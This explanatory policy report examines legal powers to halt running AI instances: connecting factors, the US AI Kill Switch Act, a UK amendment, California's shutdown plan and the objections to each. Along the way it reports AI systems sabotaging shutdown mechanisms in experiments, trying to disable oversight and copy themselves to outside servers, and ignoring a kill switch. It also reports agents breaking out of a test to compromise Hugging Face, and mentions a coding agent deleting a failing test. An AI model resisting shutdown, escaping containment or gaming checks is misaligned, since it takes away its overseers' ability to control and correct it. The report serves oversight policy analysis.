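# Halting all AI instances registered in one jurisdiction: legal authority, registration and cross-border enforcement

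## What it means to halt every AI instance registered in a jurisdiction

A jurisdiction-wide AI halt is an order from a public authority that requires the people responsible for the AI instances on its register to stop all of them. An AI instance is one running copy of an AI system, such as a single chat session or a piece of software working through a task. Registration is an entry in an official record that links the instance to an identifier and a person who answers for it. Such a halt would resemble the grounding of aircraft, but as of October 2026 no law in force appears to provide for one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study by a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven.

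### One model, many instances

A trained model is a set of stored numbers, called weights. The weights do nothing until somebody loads them onto computing hardware and runs them. Whoever holds them can run as many copies as the hardware allows, so one model can have a very large number of instances running at once.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes identifiers for individual instances. It defines an instance by its user and its context window, the text the model is currently working from. In practice, an instance is roughly one chat session. Two instances of the same model can behave quite differently because their users gave them different instructions or because an attacker has hijacked one of them. This is the main reason to act on instances and not only on models.

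Instances are hard to count, though. Under Chan and colleagues' definition, a user creates a new instance by asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance as the running software and model together with its memory, state and history at a given time. Under that definition, each run of a short-lived agent is a new instance, even if it lasts only seconds, and so is every sub-agent that a parent agent starts. If a regulator ordered all instances to stop at noon, many of them would have started less than a minute earlier, and others would have finished on their own before anyone read the order.

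Stopping matters most for agents, which are AI systems that plan and act through tools such as code, browsers and accounts, with limited human involvement. Perez points out that the model inside an agent never acts directly. When a user asks it to send an email, the model only produces a request, and an ordinary program that holds the email account sends the email. This helps a regulator a good deal, because conventional measures work on such programs. Once somebody closes the account, cuts the connection or revokes the credentials (the digital keys the agent uses to access services), the model's output has no effect on that service.

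### Who controls a running system

Running an AI instance usually involves several firms. The provider develops a model or system and offers it to others. The deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in its own work or service. Both terms follow the EU's AI Act, which in Article 3 excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes from its definition of deployers. Chan and colleagues use "deployer" differently, for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, such as OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic or Cohere. Under the EU's terms, these companies would mostly be providers. The cloud operator owns or rents out the data centre where the computation happens.

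Suppose an insurer handles claims with an agent that uses an AI company's model and runs in a separate cloud operator's data centre. The AI company can cut off the insurer's access to the model, but it cannot cancel the agent's access to the insurer's claims database. The insurer can cancel that access, but it has no control over the model's thousands of other customers. The cloud operator can switch off the machines, but it may not know which jobs belong to the insurer and would probably stop other customers' work too. Perez concludes more generally that the developer, deployer and infrastructure operator can each stop part of an agentic system, but none of them can stop all of it, and no public or private body has the authority to do so.

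Real arrangements can be longer than this, as when one company runs a system for a second, which modifies it and serves it to a third. They can also be much shorter. With an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download and run, the user may also be the provider's customer, the deployer and the owner of the machine, and the original developer cannot switch the model off. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) set out a detailed toolkit for restricting AI models after release but conceded at the start that for open-source models the restrictions are "largely unenforceable".

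### What counts as a halt

People use "halt", "pause", "shutdown" and "kill switch" for very different measures. O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit, written for AI companies rather than regulators, grades such measures from mild to severe. The mildest is throttling, such as capping how many prompts a model accepts in an hour, which slows the system but keeps it working. A company can also suspend access for particular users or disable a capability such as web browsing. Suspending one customer leaves everyone else's instances running, and it need not end a task that the customer's agent has already begun. The most severe measure is shutdown, which ranges from pulling the model off the market, through cutting power to the hardware, to deleting the model.

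The AI Act defines two product-safety measures, withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so copies that customers already have keep running. Recall covers getting the system back from deployers, taking it out of service or "disabling the use" of it. The last two come close to a halt in the sense used here. The July 2026 amendments did not change either definition in Article 3.

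Much of the writing about "halting AI" is about pausing the development of new models, which is different from stopping running instances. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, describe the main goal of a halt as stopping the advance of AI capabilities worldwide. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Halt" for a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems, and "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments impose one. The two kinds of halt partly overlap. Barnett and colleagues distinguish restrictions on training a model, modifying it after training, and running it (inference), and a halt on instances is a restriction of the last kind. But a ban on training would leave every deployed agent running, and laboratories could still train the next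 model if only deployed agents were halted. Perez criticizes the September 2026 proposals from heads of AI companies to slow development for leaving open how anyone would stop a system already in operation.

A halt order is a binding instruction from a public authority to stop AI systems that are already running. Throttling, withdrawal and development pauses are relevant only where a regulator might use them instead of a halt order, or where an existing law allows them but nothing stronger.

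### Which instances belong to a jurisdiction

An AI instance may have its operator in one country, its servers in another and its user in a third, so lawmakers have to choose which fact, known as a connecting factor, ties it to a jurisdiction. The options are the place of registration, the operator's seat (where the company running the instance has its legal home), the location of the servers, the location of the user, and the user's nationality.

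The choice changes who has to stop. Imagine that France issues a halt order and that only four instances exist.

| Instance | Place of registration | Operator's seat | Servers | User's location | User's nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | France | France | Ireland | Morocco | Moroccan |
| B | Ireland | France | France | Spain | Spanish |
| C | Ireland | United States | France | France | Belgian |
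| D | None | United States | United States | Canada | French |

An order based on registration stops only A. One based on the operator's seat stops A and B, one based on server location stops B and C, one based on the user's location stops only C, and one based on nationality stops only D. Each of the five factors picks out a different set, and an order based on registration would leave C running in France for a user there.

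Existing law already mixes several of these factors and adds others. Under *Article 2*, the AI Act applies to providers that place a system on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to deployers established or located in the Union. It also applies to providers and deployers outside the Union if people use the system's output inside it. The European Commission's text of *Recital 22* explains this output rule with the example of an EU firm that hires a firm abroad to run a high-risk system on data sent from Europe and gets the results back, without the system ever entering the EU market. *The Long-Arm Statute of the AI-Act and What to Do With It*, a legal commentary, describes the rule as new and far-reaching, and notes that it covers AI systems but not general-purpose models as such. The US government used nationality as a factor in June 2026, when it barred foreign nationals from two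 models made by the AI company Anthropic.

Registration differs from the other factors because it exists only once a state has set up a register and operators have entered their instances in it. The register gives the regulator a definite list of instances, with a responsible person for each. Because registration depends on operators, an operator may be able to register somewhere more lenient, or not register at all.

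### What a workable halt needs

Even with the connecting factor settled, an order to stop is only words until five things are in place.

One requirement is that some public body has the legal power to order the halt. The law should also say what evidence justifies the order and how the people affected can contest it. Perez finds that no AI-specific instrument in the United States grants the power to halt a running system.

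The regulator also needs a list of what the order covers. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents broke out of a test and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Perez recounts, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Identifiers might have shortened that search if the agents had carried them into Hugging Face's systems. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares such identifiers to the process numbers an operating system uses to monitor and restrict individual programs, but warns that they could be stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes these schemes as at an early stage of development and considers it too soon to tell whether they will work at scale.

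A halt order has to be carried out through controls outside the agent, because telling the model to stop is not enough. Perez cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues, with more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown. Those situations were contrived, and the models dated from 2025 or earlier. A benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios put the rate of shutdown resistance at about 16%. Neither figure measures how often this happens in ordinary use, but a regulator would be unwise to depend on the agent's cooperation. Agents can also shut down when they shouldn't. Perez describes one that shut itself down and deleted its files on the word of a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Whoever operates the controls therefore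 has to be able to check that an order is genuine.

Compliance is hard to prove because activity can continue after an agent is halted. The agent may have left scheduled tasks behind or sent instructions that other systems are still carrying out. A company's assurance that it has switched an agent off does not prove that the activity has ended, which is why the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending U.S. House bill, would follow the company's confirmation with a government audit.

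Finally, someone has to set the conditions for restart, including what evidence would show that the danger has passed, who examines it, and whether all instances return together or in stages. O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit includes one possible rule, a moratorium on redeployment until an independent review approves it. Legislators have mostly not settled these questions. None of the forty instruments in Perez's survey gives a complete account of how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve during it, or when operation may resume.

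### The three positions

Supporters of a statutory halt power want legislatures to name an authority that can order running AI systems to stop, and to require the largest AI companies to maintain the ability to comply. Opponents of a general power object that halting every registered instance would stop many useful and harmless systems along with the dangerous ones. They want regulators to act against particular systems under narrower laws. Others want the power to apply to data centres, chips and credentials, arguing that even an unregistered instance needs hardware to run and access to other systems to act.

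## The case for a statutory power to order a halt

Most supporters of a statutory halt power want something narrower than a jurisdiction-wide halt. They want the law to name an official who can order a dangerous AI system to stop, and to require the company that runs it to maintain the ability to comply. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, supports the bill. In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed a similar power with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed a shutdown requirement in 2024, endorsed a state power in November 2026.

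### Why supporters want the power now

Lieu's argument in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) begins with the shift from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport systems. An agent that has started moving money or attacking a network carries on until something stops it, whereas a chatbot's bad answer does no harm until a person acts on it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute added that frontier systems will soon be able to run cyberattacks at machine speed and give meaningful help with chemical and biological weapons. He also pointed to controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Like the shutdown experiments that Perez cites, those tests don't measure how often models behave this way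 in ordinary use.

Supporters then point to two gaps in the law. Lieu's office states that nothing currently requires developers of the most powerful models to keep a working ability to intervene when a system misbehaves. Nor does any official have clear authority to make them use it. Perez's survey supports the second point. The first is harder to judge from outside. Companies that host their own models can cut off a customer, but only they know whether they can quickly stop every running copy of a model, including agents working inside their own networks.

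The supporters also think the power should be in law before an emergency. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Lieu's office cites the June 2026 directive against Anthropic's models as an example of what happens without such a power, because the Department of Commerce "had to awkwardly use an export law" to get them shut down. This seems fair, since export law governs who may receive a technology and is an odd way to stop one that is already running.

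Some of the bill's backers also make a commercial argument. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compared shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast. He predicted, without giving evidence, that developers who can stop their agents will ship sooner and win customers in higher-stakes markets. If he is right, companies already have a good reason to build the controls, and the case for legislation must rest mainly on the government's power to order their use. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As described, that question was also about the controls rather than the power to order their use, and it is easier to support requiring companies to be able to shut down their systems than to support letting a cabinet secretary make them do it.

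The bill's supporters agree on little else. Moran said that AI is going to keep advancing "and it should". Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US executive director, called the bill a great step but said more work was needed on the risk of human extinction from superintelligent AI. Presumably, supporters who share Moran's view would want officials to use the power almost never, while those who share Leahy's would want to build on it.

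### Which companies the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

The bill was introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. By 5 October, ten more members had joined Lieu and Moran, nine of them Democrats, according to the legislation tracker PolicyRisk, which listed no roll-call votes. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The provisions described below come from a House print stamped ten days before introduction, so details of the introduced version may differ.

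The bill selects companies by size. It covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current US cloud prices. It covers a company that operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the system to third parties through a hosted service or something similar, and took in at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates' revenue. A company that spent $300 million on computing for a model and took in $200 million from it would therefore not be covered, however dangerous the model was. Read literally, the bill would also exclude a laboratory that runs a new model only for its own researchers, because the laboratory neither offers the model to third parties nor earns revenue from it.

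The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would have to update these definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The Secretary would weigh factors including the burden on small businesses, the system's potential use in cyber, chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, and how the company makes its model weights available. The bill exempts anyone who provides the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

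Covered companies would have to keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Suspending accounts comes closest to acting on individual instances. It would let a company stop one customer's hijacked agents while leaving everyone else's running. Either the Secretary or the company could identify the accounts to suspend.

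When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider a graduated framework much like O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit, but could leave it out of the final rule. One measure on the bill's list is moving operations that depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The insurer in the earlier example could then keep handling claims, perhaps by using last year's model for a week.

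### When the government could act

The Secretary could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
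- concealment, by the system, of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last item sets no minimum harm, so an incident could qualify without reaching ten deaths or $100 million. Its examples include serious incidents, such as a system changing its own safety restrictions without authorization or gaining access to its own weights. But a coding agent that deletes a failing test to make its work appear finished is also pursuing a goal nobody intended. A separate requirement that the ordered action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident would keep the Secretary from shutting down a model over that. The strength of this safeguard would depend largely on how officials and judges interpret "proportionate".

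In another respect the power is narrower than its supporters suggest. The Secretary has to find that an incident *has occurred*, whereas Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The office also claims that the bill addresses both the action against Anthropic's models and the Hugging Face break-in. But by the office's own account, the concern about Anthropic's models was their hacking ability, and the bill does not list having a dangerous ability as an incident.

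The Hugging Face case fits better, but the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke out. The government could reasonably argue that an attack on an outside company no longer counts as testing, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. It would be better to settle that question before an attack happens.

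The reporting deadline is also a weakness. A company would have 15 days from learning of a covered incident to report it. Unless officials heard about a runaway agent some other way, they could learn of it two weeks late, when an emergency power would be of little use.

### What would happen after an order

The company would have to carry out the order and, as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system was doing). This requirement rules out deletion, the most extreme step in O'Brien and colleagues' toolkit. It preserves evidence for investigators and allows a later restart. The company would then notify operators and users as far as practicable and confirm to the Secretary that the system had stopped. Officials would check this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or other forensic work, and the Secretary would report to Congress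 on the incident and the order.

A company that objects to an order has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it must comply in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and a request that gets no answer by then counts as refused. A company that uses its full 48 hours could therefore be offline for a week before its request is refused. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one, so it does not solve the restart problem Perez identified.

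A company that violates the bill's ordinary duties could face penalties of up to $2 million a day, and one that violates its emergency provisions up to $20 million a day, in both cases after notice and a chance for a hearing. How well these penalties deter a company depends on its revenue. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from the covered system, so the higher penalty would quickly ruin it. A company earning $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could afford to defy an order for some time. Against a company that large, the Secretary's power to refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court for appropriate relief, is probably more useful.

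The bill's only clause on territory allows investigations outside the United States "consistent with applicable law". The size tests do not depend on where a company or its servers are based, so a foreign developer with enough revenue would seem to qualify. But no clause extends the orders abroad, requires a foreign developer to appoint an American representative, or allows the government to block a service that ignores an order. American courts ordinarily presume that a statute does not apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The bill also leaves open whether an American company that receives an order must stop its model for customers in Canada or only for those in the United States.

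### The British amendment

In a Commons speech on 2 June 2026, Sobel argued that Britain is not truly sovereign while it is "helpless to act in an AI emergency in our country" (Parallel Parliament, *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate*, 2026). He said that data centres now count as critical national infrastructure, yet the government cannot "pull the plug" if an AI system mounts a dangerous cyberattack or takes over the data centres. He described the power to order a halt as a last resort.

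Alex Sobel proposed new clause 12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the UK's rules on the security of network and information systems. Under the text that ControlAI published as *Alex Sobel's amendment*, regulations could give the Secretary of State powers to direct the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that a data centre uses or deploys, in an "AI security or operational emergency". The Secretary of State would have these powers only if the government made regulations under the bill, which it could decline to do.

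Under Lieu and Moran's American bill, the order goes to a large AI company, while Sobel's amendment lets a minister target a data centre in Britain or a system running in one, whoever developed the model and however small the firm. This makes sense for a country that depends heavily on foreign technology, since its ministers can reach a data centre in Slough more easily than a developer in San Francisco. But an order against a whole data centre is much less targeted, because data centres usually host many services unrelated to AI.

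The UK amendment's trigger appears more forward-looking than the American one. Computer Weekly reported that the amendment would let the government intervene when an AI system poses a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security, even if nobody has died. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says it would also define superintelligence, possibly for the first time in any law, as AI that can endanger national security on its own, escape human control and "upend international stability". A minister would struggle to show that a system meets that definition before it has done some of those things.

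ControlAI counted more than ten MPs from several parties in support. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated new clauses to the bill on 16 June. In the House of Lords, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones then proposed similar emergency powers, including a power to shut data centres, and called them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. His proposal suggests that the Commons had not added Sobel's clause to the bill.

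At least one other peer, Baroness Neville-Jones, wanted to narrow the bill's reach. In an amendment paper, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, she proposed that the definition of a "data centre incident" exclude events that could have had a significant impact but did not. A minister with a last-resort power would want to hear about such near misses.

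### California's change of mind

California tried part of this two years earlier with S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required large AI developers to be able to fully shut down their models, according to eWeek's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'*. It would also have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and required them to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, according to the legislative digest in California Legislature's *SB 1047*. The bill covered danger at an earlier stage than the AI Kill Switch Act does. Its text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defines a safety incident as one that demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm, whether or not the harm follows.

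The full-shutdown duty would have made companies install a switch, but it did not in itself give any official the right to press it. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face still criticized the bill, and opponents called some of its requirements "technically infeasible", while Elon Musk supported it. Newsom vetoed it, on the grounds that it would curtail innovation, and set up an expert group instead, according to Local News Matters' *Newsom’s AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025). eWeek noted that the group's report did not mention a kill switch.

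By November 2026, Newsom was proposing stronger AI regulation than the legislation he had vetoed. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), published on 18 November, recommends state safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. To explain the urgency, the governor's office cites dozens of recent incidents in which AI models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. Politics may also have played a part. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes Newsom as widely expected to run for president, and he has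 promoted the plan as filling a gap left by the federal government.

California's Government Operations Agency wrote the underlying report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The company would be responsible first for containing a failure, and the state would step in if the company could not or would not. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing the Anadolu news agency) reports that officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction.

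The plan also covers what happens after a halt, which the AI Kill Switch Act mostly neglects. The state would have to lift an order once the imminent danger had passed, though the plan leaves open who decides that it has passed and on what evidence. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate, draw lessons and revise its safety guidance.

California's plan also handles evidence in a way better suited to emergencies. Companies currently have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, the same as in the federal bill, and the recommendations would cut this to 48 hours. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language newspaper report, the limit for imminent catastrophic risks would be 24 hours. Companies would work with cloud providers to prepare shutdown protocols covering training runs, autonomous agents and user access.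 Independent bodies would test the protocols regularly, partly to check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut them down, whereas S.B. 1047 would have required only that they be able to.

The size of catastrophe that would justify an order is less clear. According to CalMatters, existing state law defines catastrophic risk by a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or property damage. If legislators used that definition for the shutdown power, the threshold for harm would be much higher than the AI Kill Switch Act's numerical trigger, but the state could act before the harm occurred. With a fast-moving agent, acting early probably matters more than having a lower casualty threshold.

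California has no such shutdown power today, and the recommendations need legislation. The legislature was due back on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, Tino Cuéllar, welcomed the report's contribution on matters such as independent evaluation but did not go as far as endorsing the shutdown power.

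### The federal proposals of November 2026

A day after Newsom's announcement, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a federal SAFE AI Act. According to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, it combines mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting and civil penalties with "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stronger protections, so California could have its own shutdown power alongside the federal one. The same article covers an updated FRONTIER Act, with a new Office of AI Security and penalties for near misses, but does not list a shutdown power among the Act's provisions.

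Bureau of AI, which publishes advice on AI governance for company risk officers, objects that neither the California announcement nor the SAFE AI Act outline specifies what evidence would count as an emergency. That omission is forgivable in an outline. Emergency triggers are hard to draft, as the AI Kill Switch Act shows. Its most precise trigger comes too late, and its broadest could cover trivial misbehaviour. As of 23 November, neither the California plan nor either federal proposal was law. Wiener, who wrote S.B. 1047, has won a seat in Congress and pledged to introduce AI safety legislation once he is sworn in.

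### What each would need to become a jurisdiction-wide halt

These proposals all deal with a particular system or facility in an emergency. A halt of every registered instance would also stop systems that are not involved in the emergency. The supporters' arguments do not justify this on their own. It might be justified if agents are attacking and nobody knows whose they are, because a regulator would then have no particular company to send an order to. Hugging Face faced this problem in July, when it did not know whose agents were attacking.

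The AI Kill Switch Act would be hard to use in that situation. The Secretary may order only "the covered entity at issue" to act, so stopping several companies would take a separate incident finding for each. Congress would have to allow a single order covering a whole class of operators, based on evidence of a threat whose source is still unknown. It would also have to replace the revenue test with a duty to register, because a halt limited to the largest companies would miss smaller firms running equally capable models. Finally, it would have to choose a connecting factor, the link that ties an instance to a jurisdiction, so that a company with customers in forty countries knew which of its instances to stop.

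Sobel's amendment is already closer in breadth. If ministers made the regulations broad enough, they could in principle direct every data centre in Britain to shut down its AI systems, with no register and no size test. But this would halt instances according to where their servers are. A similar law in France would stop instances B and C in the table in the previous section and miss A, the only one on the French register. To halt registered instances, the British power would need a register and a duty on the people named in it to stop their instances wherever they run. It would also need a way to tell AI jobs from a data centre's other work, because otherwise the minister could only shut whole data centres or do nothing.

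Some of the largest AI companies are based in California, so a state order would reach them directly, an advantage Britain lacks. A recently signed law, A.B. 1405, will create a register of AI auditors, but the legislature would have to add one for AI systems or instances and authorize an order that covers all of them. Such an order would fit badly with the California plan's own rule that officials use the least restrictive measure. Al Bayan reports that the plan itself describes the difficulty of disabling models that already run on independent outside servers. The SAFE AI Act would need to change even more fundamentally, because its sponsors describe the authority as targeted.

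A ballot measure proposed in California comes closest to combining emergency powers with registration. According to a summary by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the legislature's nonpartisan fiscal adviser, a new commission would issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm, grant and revoke annual certifications, and collect registration fees. However, the certifications apply to companies, and the summary describes no register of the systems they run. The commission would therefore know which companies to contact but would have to ask each one which systems it was running.

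## The case against a general halt power

Opponents of a halt power object to the government ordering AI companies to switch off their systems, and their objections get stronger as the order covers more systems. Few object to companies being able to switch off their own systems. An order to stop every registered instance is therefore the hardest to defend. Governments have been slow to adopt even narrower powers. In September, Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

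### Whether an order would stop an attack

Adam Thierer, who works on technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, writes in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that it is "very unlikely" that the government could immediately use such a law to deal with a cyber intrusion. The Hugging Face break-in supports his view, because officials could not have known to send OpenAI an order until the attack was over. They could have ordered every company to stop everything, but that would have shut down many businesses, and the victim ended the attack without such an order.

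A general halt could even help the attacker. Companies now use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their networks. After the break-in, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, called for "broad access to AI for every defender". A halt would shut down the tools of defenders who had obeyed the law and registered them, while an attacker's unregistered agents kept running.

Switches can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* mentions an OpenAI agent that did not respond to a kill switch and got past several fail-safes before people stopped it by hand. This is a better reason to test the switches regularly, as California's plan would require, than to do without them.

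Thierer's objection is much weaker for slow emergencies. If attackers spent three weeks exploiting a flaw in a widely used model, officials would have time to identify the model and order its provider to halt it. But once they had identified it, they would have no need to halt the others.

### Effects on companies' own precautions

Thierer also predicts that, under a legal requirement, companies would meet the government's standard and stop there "as opposed to competing on safety". Any minimum standard carries this risk. However, he gives no evidence that AI companies compete on how well they can shut down their systems, and customers would find it hard to compare companies on this.

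Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch provisions in their contracts. Those customers would presumably keep asking for more than the law required. The law would still have a use, because a contract protects only the people who sign it. Hugging Face would have gained nothing from a clause in another company's contract with OpenAI.

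Bhargava expects opposition to the AI Kill Switch Act because the shutdown capability is "costly and burdensome" to build and existing systems don't necessarily have it. Reason warns that regulation of this kind would put American companies behind their foreign rivals, as happened with commercial drones. The United States required years of approvals and paperwork, while China was more permissive and came to dominate the market. The comparison doesn't fit the bill very well, because drone operators needed approval before they could fly, whereas the bill lets companies release systems without approval and allows intervention after an incident. The comparison fits a register better, because if a company had to register every instance before starting it, the paperwork for an instance that lasts only seconds could easily cost more than the work it does.

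CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that a mandatory kill switch would create a security vulnerability. The US National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while guaranteeing the government a way in. A year later, researchers found a flaw that let others exploit the same access. According to the article, attackers are likely to target AI shutdown mechanisms too, which would threaten the banks, power grids and water systems that come to rely on AI.

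The article notes that its comparison is limited, because the Clipper Chip put secrets at risk, whereas a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. Companies that host their own models can already cut off customers, so part of this weakness exists without any law. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would still operate the switch, but a jurisdiction-wide halt would need a new channel through which one official could reach thousands of operators at once and expect them to obey within minutes. Anyone who forged a message on that channel could shut down most of a country's AI systems. Good authentication would reduce this risk, but a single failure would still do great damage.

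### Who decides, what stops and when

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act is clearer on the first two questions than on the third, because its triggers are so uneven. A general halt would stop everything on the register, which makes its scope clear but its use much harder to justify. Officials would have to explain why evidence about a few agents was a reason to stop all of them.

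*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint, that current proposals focus too much on who should decide and too little on how anyone would carry out the decision.

The Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for users' control over their own software, objects to central control of any kind. FOSS Force's *The FSF's Warning on AI Kill Switches* (2026) reports that the foundation's campaigns manager, Greg Farough, accepts the idea of a kill switch but would trust neither AI companies nor an "independent organization" with it. The article interprets this to mean that only the person using the software should be able to switch it off. That rule is reasonable for a model that runs on someone's own laptop and affects nobody else, but it gives no protection against a user who is deliberately attacking other people or who hasn't noticed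 that somebody has hijacked his agent.

Thierer's main worry is abuse. He calls a mandatory kill switch over any information technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and he also objects on First Amendment grounds. Reason mentions a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because of fears for free speech.

A dispute between the US government and Anthropic shows the worry is realistic. Anthropic's contract talks with the Department of War (the Pentagon) collapsed in February 2026. The company had refused to allow the use of its AI for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons, according to AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*. President Trump then banned its AI tool from government use, and the department designated the company a "supply chain risk". In March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for northern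 California blocked these measures while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as saying that if the department was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", Anthropic's model. She thought the measures looked like punishment and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". Chambers' *The Department's War with Anthropic* adds that she found Anthropic likely to win on due process and administrative law, and that the government had not followed the safeguards Congress put in the statute.

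At least one judge thinks that officials probably used national security powers to punish an AI company for what it said in public. Officials might misuse a power to order shutdowns in the same way. But the government had not ordered Anthropic to stop running anything, and the court did not rule on halt orders. To win a retaliation claim, AEI explains, Anthropic has to prove that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's actions. A company whose agents were attacking a hospital would struggle to prove this about an order to halt them. The injunction also left the government free to take any lawful action it could have taken before the dispute, as Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* (2026) points out. The ruling was also preliminary. Lawfare later covered a hearing at which both sides sought a final decision, and Anthropic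 has filed a second case.

A general halt would also be a clumsy way to punish one company, because it would hit all its competitors too. The AI Kill Switch Act's targeted orders would suit a vindictive official better. With a general halt, officials would be more likely to show favouritism afterwards, when they decided who was exempt and who could restart first. A government could also time a halt to keep everyone from using AI during an election or a wave of protests.

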